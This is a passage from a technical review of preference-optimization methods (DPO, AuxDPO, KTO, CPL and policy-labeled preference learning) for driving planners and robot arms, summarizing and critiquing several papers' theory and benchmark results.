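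Gopalan and colleagues prove that this can make a policy worse, using an example with three options and one adjustable number. It translates easily to driving. An obstacle lies ahead, and passing it on the right has a reward of 2, passing on the left 1, and driving straight at it 0. The planner has a single parameter $\theta$, a steering bias. It chooses left, right and straight in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta=0$. A higher bias makes left more likely and right less likely, so the planner can't make both swerves more likely than driving straight. With $\beta=1$, training gives:

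| Pairs in the dataset | Left | Right | Straight | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Left-straight only | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Left-right only | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| Right-straight only | 2% | 87% | 12% | 1.75 |
| All three, equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

When training uses only left-straight pairs, the labels correctly favor left, but the best maneuver becomes the least likely and the average reward falls. Training on only right-straight pairs gives a higher average reward than RLHF, because DPO moves further from the reference policy than the penalty would justify.

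Gopalan and colleagues contrast DPO with RLHF, which cannot lower the average reward in their analysis. The comparison somewhat favors RLHF, because in practice its reward model has to learn from the same pairs as DPO, and left-straight pairs contain no information about the right-hand side. RLHF's advantage is that its reward model can be larger or more flexible than the policy.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the DPO loss to account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot act on. In the example, the true rewards for left, right and straight, $(1,2,0)$, split into $(-0.5,0.5,0)$, which the steering bias can express, and $(1.5,1.5,0)$. The second part raises the reward for both swerves equally, so near $\theta=0$ it does not favor changing the bias in either direction. Once the added variables account for this part, the remaining reward favors the right, even if left-straight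 pairs dominate the data. The data must still include some pairs with the right-hand pass. Gopalan and colleagues report that, for language models, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.

### Coverage

Comparisons have good coverage if they include every trajectory that the policy might produce and link those trajectories to one another, either directly or through other trajectories. If raters compare human drives only with human drives and planner drives only with planner drives, the labels rank the drives within each group but don't indicate which group is better. Adding ten points to every human drive's score would leave the loss unchanged.

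With finite data, long chains of comparisons are also less accurate than direct ones. One hundred comparisons of two evenly matched stops estimate the gap between their scores with a standard error of about 0.2. If the two stops are linked only through a chain of nine others, with 100 comparisons per link, the error grows to about 0.63. Obvious contrasts give poor estimates too. If raters choose one stop over another 99 times in 100, the standard error is about 1, because the estimate depends on a single dissenting answer.

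Poor coverage creates a further risk for DPO, whose loss contains only the trajectories in the pairs. The loss improves even when both trajectories in a pair become less likely, as long as the preferred one's probability falls by a smaller factor than the rejected one's. The policy can then move the lost probability to a third trajectory that nobody has compared. Gopalan and colleagues cite several studies in which training made preferred answers less likely. They also discuss a counterexample by Song and colleagues (2024), in which scores close to the true ones correspond to a policy far from the reference. Gopalan and colleagues question whether DPO would ever reach that policy, and note that their own example goes wrong even though the reference policy gives every option the same probability.

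Both papers are about language models. Chen and colleagues checked their theory against real preference data, and Gopalan and colleagues used small artificial problems and language-model tuning. Neither group measured the size of these effects in a driving planner, which outputs short paths instead of long texts. Some planners choose from a fixed list of paths, which makes coverage easier to check.

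### Which unsafe path to reject

Shang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence from driving, because their ablation changes only the rule for choosing the rejected trajectory. Their planner selects from 8,192 candidate trajectories, each the center of a cluster of recorded human trajectories. This reduces the smoothness problem that Tian and Goel observed, since the preferred and rejected trajectories are both averages of human driving.

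At each DPO iteration, they sample 1,024 paths from the current policy. The combined score that decides the preferred path weights the NAVSIM score ten times as heavily as similarity to the human path. NAVSIM computes its score as

$$\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

where NC is for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, and C for comfort. Shang and colleagues treat a path as unsafe if it scores below 0.3. A path with full marks for NC, DAC and TTC scores at least 0.42, so the unsafe paths are mainly collisions, near-collisions and departures from the road.

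The naive rule for forming a pair rejects the sample with the lowest combined score. Shang and colleagues propose two alternatives. The *imitation-based* rule rejects the unsafe path closest to the human's path, and the *distance-based* rule rejects the unsafe path closest to the preferred path. For example, if the human passes a parked van with a meter of clearance, the imitation-based rule might reject a path that clips the van's mirror, while the naive rule might reject a swerve onto the sidewalk.

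| Rejected path | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Lowest combined score | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| Unsafe, closest to the preferred path | 98.1 | 98.2 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 89.7 |
| Unsafe, closest to the human path | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

DPO with naive pairs adds 0.5 points over the planner without DPO, and the imitation-based rule adds another 0.7. The paper's text reports gains of 0.9 and 1.2 over naive pairs, but according to its table those are gains over the planner without DPO.

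The naive pairs prevent nearly as many collisions as the imitation-based ones. Better rejected trajectories mainly help the car stay on the road and make progress. This is probably because a swerve onto the sidewalk differs from good driving in direction, speed and safety, so the network can satisfy the loss by learning any of these differences. The path that clips the mirror matches good driving in direction and speed and clearly differs only in safety.

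The gains are small. Naive and imitation-based pairs differ in drivable-area compliance by about 70 of NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, and the table has no margins of error. Shang and colleagues keep the pretraining loss during DPO and add a further KL penalty, both of which limit how far any choice of pairs can change the planner.

NAVSIM's formula is used both to identify unsafe paths in training and to score driving in the test. The ablation shows that rejecting paths carefully teaches the planner this formula more effectively, but human raters might not notice the improvement. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't capture every risk. They also tested the complete method on Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the planner drives whole routes. The planner successfully completed 30.62% of the routes, against 30.00% for the best rival in their comparison, but they didn't test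 the rejection rules separately there.

### Eleven machine-labeled pairs or three human-rated ones

*VL-DPO* compares two sources of preference pairs. In its main method, the driving model samples 12 paths per scene, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, chooses the best one from camera images and overhead drawings. Pairing the chosen path with each of the others gives 11 pairs. The alternative uses the three paths per scene that human raters scored for WOD-E2E, which form three pairs.

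The table gives the rater score (RFS) and the distance error (ADE) over 5 seconds.

| Training | RFS | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Machine-labeled pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and human-rated pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and machine-labeled pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

The paper attributes the higher RFS from training on machine-labeled pairs to their number and variety, and describes human labels as limited and sometimes noisy. This may be right, but the two sets of pairs also differ in the judge and the source of the paths, and the experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of having more pairs. The machine-labeled pairs come from the driving model itself, so they cover mistakes it makes. The human-rated paths come from another model, and some of the rejected ones may be paths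 the driving model would rarely choose.

The 11 pairs also contain less information than 11 independent comparisons would, because they all have the same winner. They record one choice out of 12 and don't rank the losers. A choice among 12 options contains at most 3.6 bits of information, and a full ranking of three contains 2.6. The human scores also record how much better one path is than another, though ordinary DPO doesn't use this.

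The lower error from training on human-rated pairs is easier to explain. The paper measures ADE against the top-rated path, and those pairs train the model toward similar top-rated paths.

Among the pretrained model's samples, the path that Gemini chose had an average RFS of 7.30, only slightly better than the 7.23 for the path to which the model assigned the highest probability. Training on Gemini's choices still produced a surprisingly large gain of 0.32 over imitation. The choices may be more useful in aggregate than individually, or some of the gain may come from DPO training itself. A control that chose one of the 12 paths at random and rejected the rest would help to settle this, but the ablation doesn't include one.

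Another result in the paper suggests that Gemini's information about the scene matters more than the preference pairs. When the researchers gave the driving model Gemini's recommended maneuver, such as "left lane change", as an input and trained it by imitation, it reached an RFS of 8.06 and an ADE of 2.72 meters without any preference pairs. But the car then needs Gemini's recommendation while driving, whereas DPO needs it only in training.

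*VL-DPO* also leaves unclear which human labels the researchers used for training, since the public ratings cover only the validation scenes. The paper says that every scene has three rated paths and describes the test ratings as held out. Five of its six authors have Waymo addresses, so they may have had unreleased ratings for the training scenes, but the paper doesn't mention any. Outside researchers can't repeat the imitation stage or the comparison with human-rated pairs using the public training set.

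A fair comparison would have raters and Gemini choose among the same paths and label the same number of pairs. For now, the result shows that pairs from a model's own samples can be no less useful than a few expert-rated pairs, at least when the model also trains on human-rated paths. Training on machine-labeled pairs alone raised ADE by 0.68 meters. DPO could have caused this by moving probability to paths that Gemini never compared.

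### Pairs that go out of date

*VL-DPO* samples its paths from a frozen model, while Shang and colleagues draw new samples as the planner changes. Fixed pairs take fewer resources, but they gradually stop covering the policy's behavior as it trains. For example, a planner that has learned not to clip mirrors may start leaving too little room on the other side, and the old pairs contain no examples of that error.

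*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) refreshes its pairs throughout training, but uses them to train the surrounding traffic instead of the car. In its system, ADV-0, a generator proposes dangerous paths for another vehicle, such as a sharp cut-in, and a driving policy learns to handle them. The generator samples several paths in each scene, and a quick formula estimates how well the current driving policy would do against each one. The "preferred" path in a pair is the one worse for the car. A DPO loss then updates the generator, with its pretrained version as a frozen reference policy.

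Here both the paths and their labels become outdated. A cut-in may be the more dangerous of two paths at first, but not after the car has learned to brake for cut-ins. With ordinary preference data, raters' standards would presumably stay the same, so old labels would remain correct even if they became less useful.

The researchers trained driving policies with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and tested each in five kinds of simulated traffic. The average crash rates were:

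| Traffic during training | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 0.320 |
| Dangerous paths from a fixed generator | 0.258 |
| Dangerous paths from a generator trained on refreshed pairs | 0.240 |

Most of the improvement comes from using dangerous paths at all. Refreshing the pairs lowers the crash rate for all six algorithms, by a further 0.018 on average. TD3 accounts for more than half of this reduction, with its rate falling from 0.314 to 0.255. The average reduction for the other five is about 0.01. The fixed generator had no preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the advantage of fresh pairs over old ones.

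The refreshed pairs seem to have improved coverage. Rare types of traffic behavior rose from 14% to 25% of the generator's output. Training the driving policy took about 30% longer.

### Close pairs or distant ones

ADV-0 also tested how strictly to filter pairs by the difference between their two estimated outcomes. Keeping every pair, however small the difference, gave an average of 7.6 valid pairs and a crash rate of 0.255. Requiring a difference of at least 5 points reduced the average to 4.0 pairs and the crash rate to 0.240. Raising the minimum to 8 points reduced the average to 2.5 pairs, but the crash rate rose slightly to 0.244.

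ADV-0 also discards pairs whose two paths are close together. A minimum distance of 2 meters gave a crash rate of 0.240, compared with 0.246 for 1 meter. Shang and colleagues, however, got better results by using unsafe paths close to good ones as the rejected examples. The results probably differ because of the labels. ADV-0's quick formula has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the outcomes of full simulations, so it can easily rank two similar paths wrongly. Shang and colleagues take their labels directly from the simulator that also tests the planner, so two nearby paths with very different scores form a reliable contrast.

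If this explanation is correct, engineers should choose close pairs only when the judge can tell them apart. This is a concern for vision-language models because they judge from drawings, where a path that clips a mirror may look much like one that misses it. A better judge also helps directly. In ADV-0, a cruder formula with a correlation of 0.58 raised the crash rate to 0.270, while labels from full simulations lowered it only slightly, to 0.237.

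### Refreshing can also go wrong

Sampling new pairs from the current policy creates a feedback loop, because the policy influences the comparisons that will train it next. Chen and colleagues prove that such loops can oscillate or collapse. A policy that usually brakes behind the cyclist will produce mostly comparisons with braking, and continuing wins 70% of those. Training then favors continuing, but continuing loses most comparisons with nudging, so the policy moves toward nudging and eventually back to braking.

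If the preferences have a clear and consistent order, the policy may instead collapse to almost always choosing the same option. Frequent braking would be a poor default for a car even if raters liked it best in most scenes. Both problems are more likely when each update is large and most samples come from the current policy. Updating the reference policy too can increase instability, because nothing then keeps the policy close to its starting point.

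ADV-0 keeps its reference policy frozen, and none of its five long training runs diverged. This result is encouraging but limited, because the runs lasted two million steps and the generator had by then moved further from its reference than the fixed generator's output had.

### Labels without pairs

Some methods avoid pairing altogether. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), first developed for language models, needs only a label for each trajectory, desirable or undesirable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, apply it to a planner called EMPlan. (They are a different group from the one that analyzed IPO.) The method first measures how much more likely a path $y$ in scene $x$ has become since pretraining:

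$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It compares this with a reference point $z_0$ and minimizes the average of $w(y)\,\big(1-v(x,y)\big)$, where $w$ is an adjustable weight and

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

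For example, with $\beta=1$, equal weights and $z_0=0$, a path that has become twice as likely contributes a loss of 0.33 if desirable and 0.67 if undesirable. The reference point $z_0$ replaces the second trajectory in a DPO pair.

EMPlan starts with 256 candidate paths per scene and keeps the quarter closest to the human path. It scores these with the NAVSIM simulator, plus a small term for similarity to human driving. It labels paths that score above −0.6 on a logarithmic scale as desirable and those below −1.0 as undesirable. $z_0$ is the average $r_\theta$ of the paths in between.

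The NAVSIM score rose from 88.3 to 89.6 after this training. The gain of 1.3 is about the same as the 1.2 Shang and colleagues gained from DPO, but the planners use different sensors and networks, so the results don't show whether KTO or DPO works better. The researchers combined KTO with a second loss that trains the planner to predict the simulator's scores, and they didn't test either loss alone, so KTO's own contribution is unclear. When they changed only the form of the second loss, the score fell to 89.0. They warn that preference training by itself can be unstable.

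Chen and colleagues argue that strict pairs waste data. Shang and colleagues, for example, use only two of their 1,024 samples at a time. But once a simulator has scored every path, engineers can form as many pairs as they want without further scoring. Unpaired labels are more valuable when there are no alternatives to compare, as in a road log with a single drive through each scene. EMPlan doesn't test that case, because all its labels come from simulated candidates. The researchers name this reliance on a simulator as a limitation.

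KTO also requires labels that mean the same thing in every scene. DPO compares two paths from the same scene, so the scene's difficulty cancels out. EMPlan's fixed thresholds don't adjust for difficulty. In a hard scene, every path near the human's may score below −1.0, and training then lowers the probability of all of them. Because the probabilities of the 256 candidates add up to one, some of the lost probability can shift to paths far from the human's, which have no preference labels. The loss for predicting simulator scores covers every candidate and may prevent this.

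The thresholds can accidentally determine whether an important behavior counts as desirable. A car that stands still safely and comfortably but makes no progress gets $\log(7/12)\approx-0.54$ from the simulator, so whether standing still counts as desirable depends on the small similarity term, which can push the total below the −0.6 threshold.

Training on unpaired labels, as KTO does, doesn't remove the effect of trajectory choice. If engineers labeled human drives as desirable and planner drives as undesirable, KTO could learn to recognize the source instead of good driving, just as DPO can. EMPlan avoids this because one planner generates all of its labeled paths, but a team that added human logs to make up for a missing simulator would reintroduce the problem.

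## When the data do not say which policy produced them

Many datasets, such as Waymo's public driving logs, don't record which behavior policy produced each trajectory. This matters less in text, where a rater usually reads a finished answer that contains every word the model chose. In driving and robotics, the outcome of an action also depends on chance and on what the same driver or robot does next.

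Suppose a drawer jams when a robot pulls it. The first pull may have been crooked, the rail may have been sticky, or the robot may have handled a small snag badly a second later. Engineers often can't tell which from a single recording. If they know which policy controlled the robot, they can look at that policy's other attempts, and if drawers jam mostly for that policy, the rail is probably fine. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that uses information about which policy controlled the robot.

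### Three scores for a segment

Raters often judge a segment that stops before the outcome is clear, so any method has to assume how they score it. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected total future reward from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ the expected total if the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses the actions after it. A star marks the best policy. The main methods use three different scores, and all of these methods put the difference between two segments' scores into the Bradley-Terry formula.

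| Score | Sum over the segment's steps | Who acts after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $r(s_t,a_t)$ | Nobody, since later rewards don't count |
| Optimal advantage | $Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)$ | The best policy |
| Negative regret | $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)$ | The policy that produced the segment |

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use "regret" to mean the negative of the optimal advantage, which doesn't involve the behavior policy. Cho and colleagues use the word only for the version that involves it, and this report does the same from here on.

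Knox and colleagues show the weakness of partial return with two segments of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds toward the wall but the segment ends before the crash, so the car loses no reward. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. Partial return ranks the first segment higher, while optimal advantage ranks the second higher because the driver did the best thing available at each step. Partial return can also rank a bad decision higher because of a lucky result, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins.

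Knox and colleagues then collected human preferences in a simple grid world. Optimal advantage predicted these preferences better than partial return did, and it led to policies that fit people's interests better. However, the grid world had no randomness, so the data don't show whether people excuse bad outcomes caused by chance. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and the labeling interface.

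The choice of score matters less for complete trajectories than for short segments from longer runs, like those An and colleagues drew at random. Without randomness, if two segments start in the same state and both run until the task ends, partial return and optimal advantage give the same preference probabilities.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) take the summed-reward approach to an extreme in *Binary Reward Labeling*. They give every step of a chosen segment a reward of +1 and every step of a rejected segment −1, and prove that these labels fit the preferences best if no combination of state and action appears twice. A clumsy step in a chosen segment still gets +1, whichever policy produced it. Even so, on standard D4RL data, training with these labels often gave results comparable to training with the true rewards.

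*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers one reason why summed-reward methods work so well. If raters judge by optimal advantage, a network that engineers train as a reward model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage instead. Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. The best action in every state then has a reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so an algorithm can find the best action without looking ahead. But if approximation errors make the total reward around some loop positive, a robot can keep earning reward by repeating the loop.

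### Learning a policy from optimal advantage

*Contrastive preference learning* (CPL) removes the reward model altogether. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns a bonus for randomness, set by a number $\alpha$. In that framework,

$$Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

so an action's optimal advantage is just the logarithm of its probability under the best policy, multiplied by $\alpha$. Replacing the unknown best policy with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the loss, here without discounting:

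$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)-\alpha\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\Big)\right]$$

The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected segments. Unlike DPO, CPL can compare segments that begin in different states, because the optimal advantage subtracts the value of each state. A robot that starts out falling can therefore score well for a good recovery, provided raters give it credit for recovering.

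On simulated robot tasks, CPL matched earlier methods while training 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. Hejna and colleagues also prove that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons and raters judge by optimal advantage. The proof doesn't require knowing which policy produced the data, because $Q^*$ is defined as if the best policy takes over after each action, whoever was in control before. So CPL should work on data of mixed origin if its assumption about raters is correct, which Cho and colleagues dispute.

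### A mug by the handle or by the rim

The paper illustrates the problem with two states. A weak policy does better from the second state, where it earns 10, and the best policy does better from the first, where it earns 20. The first state could be holding a mug by its handle, and the second holding it by its rim. The other two numbers in this table are invented to complete the example.

| Who controls the robot | Earns from the handle | Earns from the rim |
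|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 0 | 10 |
| Best policy | 20 | 10 |

Suppose 70% of the trajectories come from the weak policy, and raters prefer whichever attempt earns more. Holding the rim always earns 10, so raters prefer it whenever the weak policy was holding the handle, which is 70% of the time. With policy labels, a learner can learn that the handle is better for the skilled policy. Without them, the data look as if they came from a single policy and the handle slipped by chance 70% of the time, however well the robot held it. This is *likelihood mismatch*, the error of attributing a difference in outcomes to chance in the environment when it came from the behavior policy.

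A robot that learns from these unlabeled data will reach for the rim. This is a mistake if the robot could learn to grasp the handle well, but many small networks can't match the best policy. For a robot that runs one of these networks, the rim may be the right choice, even though the robot learned to prefer it for the wrong reason.

The example also depends on what raters respond to. If they watched only the grasp and imagined an expert finishing the task, they would always prefer the handle, and the missing label would cause no problem.

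### From regret to a training loss

To use negative regret for training, Cho and colleagues have to write $Q^\pi$, the value under the behavior policy, in terms of probabilities. Suppose policy $\pi$ acts for one step in state $s$ and the best policy acts afterward. Since $Q^*(s,a)=V^*(s)+\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, the expected loss from that step is

$$V^*(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^*(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]=\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

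If $\pi$ stays in control, it incurs such a loss in every later state. Adding them up gives the paper's main theorem:

$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a)=\alpha\,\bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a),\qquad \bar D=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{l\ge 1}\gamma^l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_l$ is the state $l$ steps later, and $\gamma$ discounts distant steps. The sum starts at $l=1$ because both policies take the same first action $a$. The negative regret of one step is then

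$$Q^\pi(s,a)-V^*(s)=\alpha\big(\log\pi^*(a\mid s)-\bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a)\big)$$

The first term is CPL's score. The second subtracts a penalty for how far the behavior policy will later deviate from the best policy.

To see how much the penalty can matter, suppose that every state offers a good action and a poor one. The best policy chooses the good one 90% of the time, and a weak policy chooses it 50% of the time. Each later step under the weak policy costs a KL divergence of 0.51. With ten later steps, no discounting and $\alpha=1$, the scores for the first action are:

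| First action | Policy in control | Optimal advantage | Negative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Best | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Good | Weak | −0.11 | −5.21 |
| Poor | Best | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Poor | Weak | −2.30 | −7.41 |

Raters who judge by regret would prefer the best policy's poor action to the weak policy's good action 95% of the time. CPL would learn from these pairs that the poor action is better. A learner with policy labels can attribute the preference to what the weak policy does afterward.

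*Policy-labeled preference learning* (PPL) uses this score in the usual logistic loss. With $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the policies that produced the preferred and rejected segments, and $\mathrm{Reg}$ for regret measured against the trainable policy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPL}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t \mathrm{Reg}^{\pi^-}(s_t^-,a_t^-)-\sum_t\mathrm{Reg}^{\pi^+}(s_t^+,a_t^+)\Big)\right]$$

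Training raises the probability of the preferred actions, as CPL does. It also pulls the trainable policy toward $\pi^+$ and away from $\pi^-$. This pull could worsen the problem Tian and Goel warned about in pairs where the preferred trajectory is human and the rejected one is machine-generated, because it moves the policy directly toward one source and away from the other.

### The short look-ahead

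Computing $\bar D$ exactly would require running the old behavior policies again from every step of every segment. Cho and colleagues instead use the recorded segment as the only rollout and look ahead $L$ steps. For the preferred segment, they replace $\bar D$ with

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi^+(a_{t+l}^+\mid s_{t+l}^+)}{\pi_\theta(a_{t+l}^+\mid s_{t+l}^+)}$$

This term is an average, whereas the theorem uses a sum. Shrinking the term is reasonable because, without discounting, the exact formula counts a weakness at the last step of a 64-step segment in the regret of all 63 earlier steps. But the change is large enough to reverse the predicted preference. In the example with good and poor actions, averaging reduces the weak policy's penalty from 5.11 to 0.51. The weak policy's good action then scores −0.62, above the best policy's poor action at −2.30, and the averaged formula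 predicts that 84% of raters prefer the good action. The exact formula predicts that 95% prefer the poor one. The theorem is therefore only a loose guide to what the practical loss does.

With $L=0$, the look-ahead disappears and the loss is exactly CPL's. The loss also reduces to CPL's if the best policy produced every segment, because the exact penalty is then zero. If the reference policy produced both segments, the look-ahead contains DPO's ratio of the trainable policy to the reference policy, but CPL's term remains in the loss. Cho and colleagues say that the method becomes DPO in this case, which is true only loosely.

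### What a policy label has to contain

The look-ahead formula needs the probability that the behavior policy gave to each recorded action. Engineers can easily save these probabilities when a learned policy drives, but a human driver does not provide them. DROID identifies the operator of every trajectory, but estimating the probabilities would require training a separate model of each of the 50 operators, on an average of about 1,500 successful attempts each. Errors in those models would affect the loss.

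Pooled robot data create another difficulty because the laboratories that contributed to Open X-Embodiment record actions under different conventions. The probabilities must refer to the same actions as the trainable policy's.

Even exact probabilities are only fixed numbers during training in the formula above, so they can change how strongly training acts on a pair but not which actions it makes more likely within that pair. In an appendix, Cho and colleagues instead write the term with the full KL divergence between the two policies in each recorded state. That version pulls the trainable policy toward the behavior policy's whole distribution over actions in each state, so it needs either that distribution or the behavior policy itself, which is much more than most datasets record.

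When the source is unknown, Cho and colleagues use a *pseudo-label*. They pretend that a deterministic policy produced the segment and was certain to take each recorded action. For continuous actions the KL divergence from such a policy is infinite, so they keep only the part that depends on the trainable policy:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\pi_\theta(a_{t+l}\mid s_{t+l})$$

They add this to CPL's score. If the look-ahead is short compared with the segment, most actions now count twice, once directly and once through the look-ahead of earlier steps. The result is close to CPL with $\alpha$ doubled. Pseudo-labels contain no information about who acted, so they can't correct likelihood mismatch the way real labels might.

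Kang and colleagues try to infer something like a policy label from each trajectory. They train a network to compress the trajectory into a short code, and a policy to reproduce the trajectory from that code. They then use the preference data to choose which code the policy receives when the robot acts. If skilled and clumsy trajectories get different codes, the code can stand in for a policy label. But the network encodes the whole trajectory, including the effects of luck, so in the mug example it could give similar codes to a skilled grasp and a clumsy one that happened to hold.

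### Results on six simulated tasks

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, including picking an object from a bin, opening a door and opening a drawer. For the *homogeneous* data, they ran a partly trained policy that succeeds about 50% of the time, with random noise in its actions. For the *heterogeneous* data, they mixed runs of that policy with runs of one that succeeds 20% of the time. Each comparison used two 64-step segments. In the *dense* sets they compared every segment with every other, and in the *sparse* sets they used each segment once.

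They compared PPL with supervised fine-tuning, P-IQL and CPL, none of which use policy labels. Supervised fine-tuning only imitates the preferred segments. P-IQL learns a reward model from the comparisons and then applies IQL, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that An and colleagues also used. The table gives success rates in percent on the dense sets, and the last two columns are plain averages of the published figures.

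| Method | Bin picking, homogeneous | Bin picking, mixed | Door opening, homogeneous | Door opening, mixed | Six tasks, homogeneous | Six tasks, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.7 | 18.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 58.4 | 42.7 |
| CPL | 22.7 | 1.2 | 29.0 | 17.3 | 50.9 | 34.1 |
| P-IQL | 62.0 | 51.2 | 47.7 | 32.0 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| PPL | 83.5 | 59.7 | 39.3 | 25.8 | 68.2 | 57.5 |

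In bin picking, CPL almost stopped working on the mixed data, while PPL still succeeded in more than half of its attempts. PPL's success rate had a standard deviation of 18.6 points, however, across only four training runs. PPL also had the highest average on both kinds of data, with about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL.

Across the six tasks and two kinds of mixed data, dense and sparse, PPL came first in seven of twelve cases and P-IQL in the other five, sometimes by less than a point. Cho and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they write that PPL "consistently outperforms other methods". P-IQL stayed ahead on door opening in all four datasets. PPL earned the highest total reward on that task but often failed to open the door, which Cho and colleagues blame on an imprecise reward function that a policy can exploit.

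The evidence that PPL is robust to mixed data comes mostly from the sparse sets, where the same number of comparisons covers a wider range of segments. On those sets, mixing lowered PPL's average success rate by 5.5 points and P-IQL's by 10.9. On the dense sets, the drops were about the same, 10.7 points for PPL and 10.4 for P-IQL, even though P-IQL uses no policy labels.

P-IQL's good performance fits Knox and colleagues' analysis of summed rewards. P-IQL is based on the incorrect assumption that raters add up rewards, but the function it learns can still lead to a good policy. P-IQL also learns its own value function, which may help it account for the consequences of each action.

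Another experiment used data that the learner collected as it trained, so every policy label was available. Each comparison paired the latest version of the policy with one of the previous 25. Across five tasks, PPL performed about as well as PEBBLE, an established method that learns a reward model, while using only 8.8% as many parameters. PPL also did without the separate stage of preference-free training that PEBBLE starts with. But Cho and colleagues found the training quite sensitive to which segments they chose for comparison.

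### Mixing policies also lowered the quality of the data

The mixed sets have more sources than the homogeneous ones, but they also have more failures, because the added policy succeeds only 20% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning does not model preferences, so likelihood mismatch cannot affect it, yet it lost an average of 15.7 points in the dense sets, nearly as much as CPL, which lost 16.8. Most of CPL's decline may therefore come from worse trajectories. An experiment could separate the two effects by mixing two policies that each succeed 50% of the time but do the task differently.

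The pseudo-label experiment gives better evidence. Replacing the real labels with pseudo-labels reduced PPL's performance slightly on homogeneous data and much more on mixed data. The replacement changes only the information about the source of the trajectories, not the trajectories or comparisons themselves, so real labels seem to help more when the sources vary.

The same experiment makes the comparison with CPL harder to interpret. PPL with pseudo-labels uses the same information as CPL, yet on homogeneous data it came close to full PPL, which beat CPL by 17 points in the dense set. Most of PPL's advantage on those data must therefore come from the form of the loss and not from knowing which policy produced the data. Cho and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 for both methods, but pseudo-labels in effect nearly double it when the look-ahead is short. Running CPL with $\alpha=0.2$ would be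 an easy way to check whether this explains some of the gap.

CPL also did much better on the datasets of Hejna and colleagues, who introduced it. When Cho and colleagues reran it there as a check, it averaged 64.0% on the dense set, against 65.0% for PPL. The figures Hejna and colleagues originally reported average 66.6%. On bin picking, CPL reached 76.0% in the rerun and 22.7% on the new homogeneous data, though policies with a success rate of about 50% produced both sets. On button pressing, it did worse in the rerun, at 24.9%, than on the new data, at 64.3%.

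Hejna and colleagues cut off each trajectory after a success so that successful steps wouldn't dominate the data, but Cho and colleagues kept the full recordings. Cho and colleagues also skipped an extra round of training for the network that produced the preference labels, which they admit may have made the labels noisier. And they turned off dropout, a common protection against overfitting, which they had kept for the rerun. Together, these changes lowered CPL's score on bin picking by 53 points, while adding a second behavior policy lowered it by 21.5.

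### Labels that no person gave

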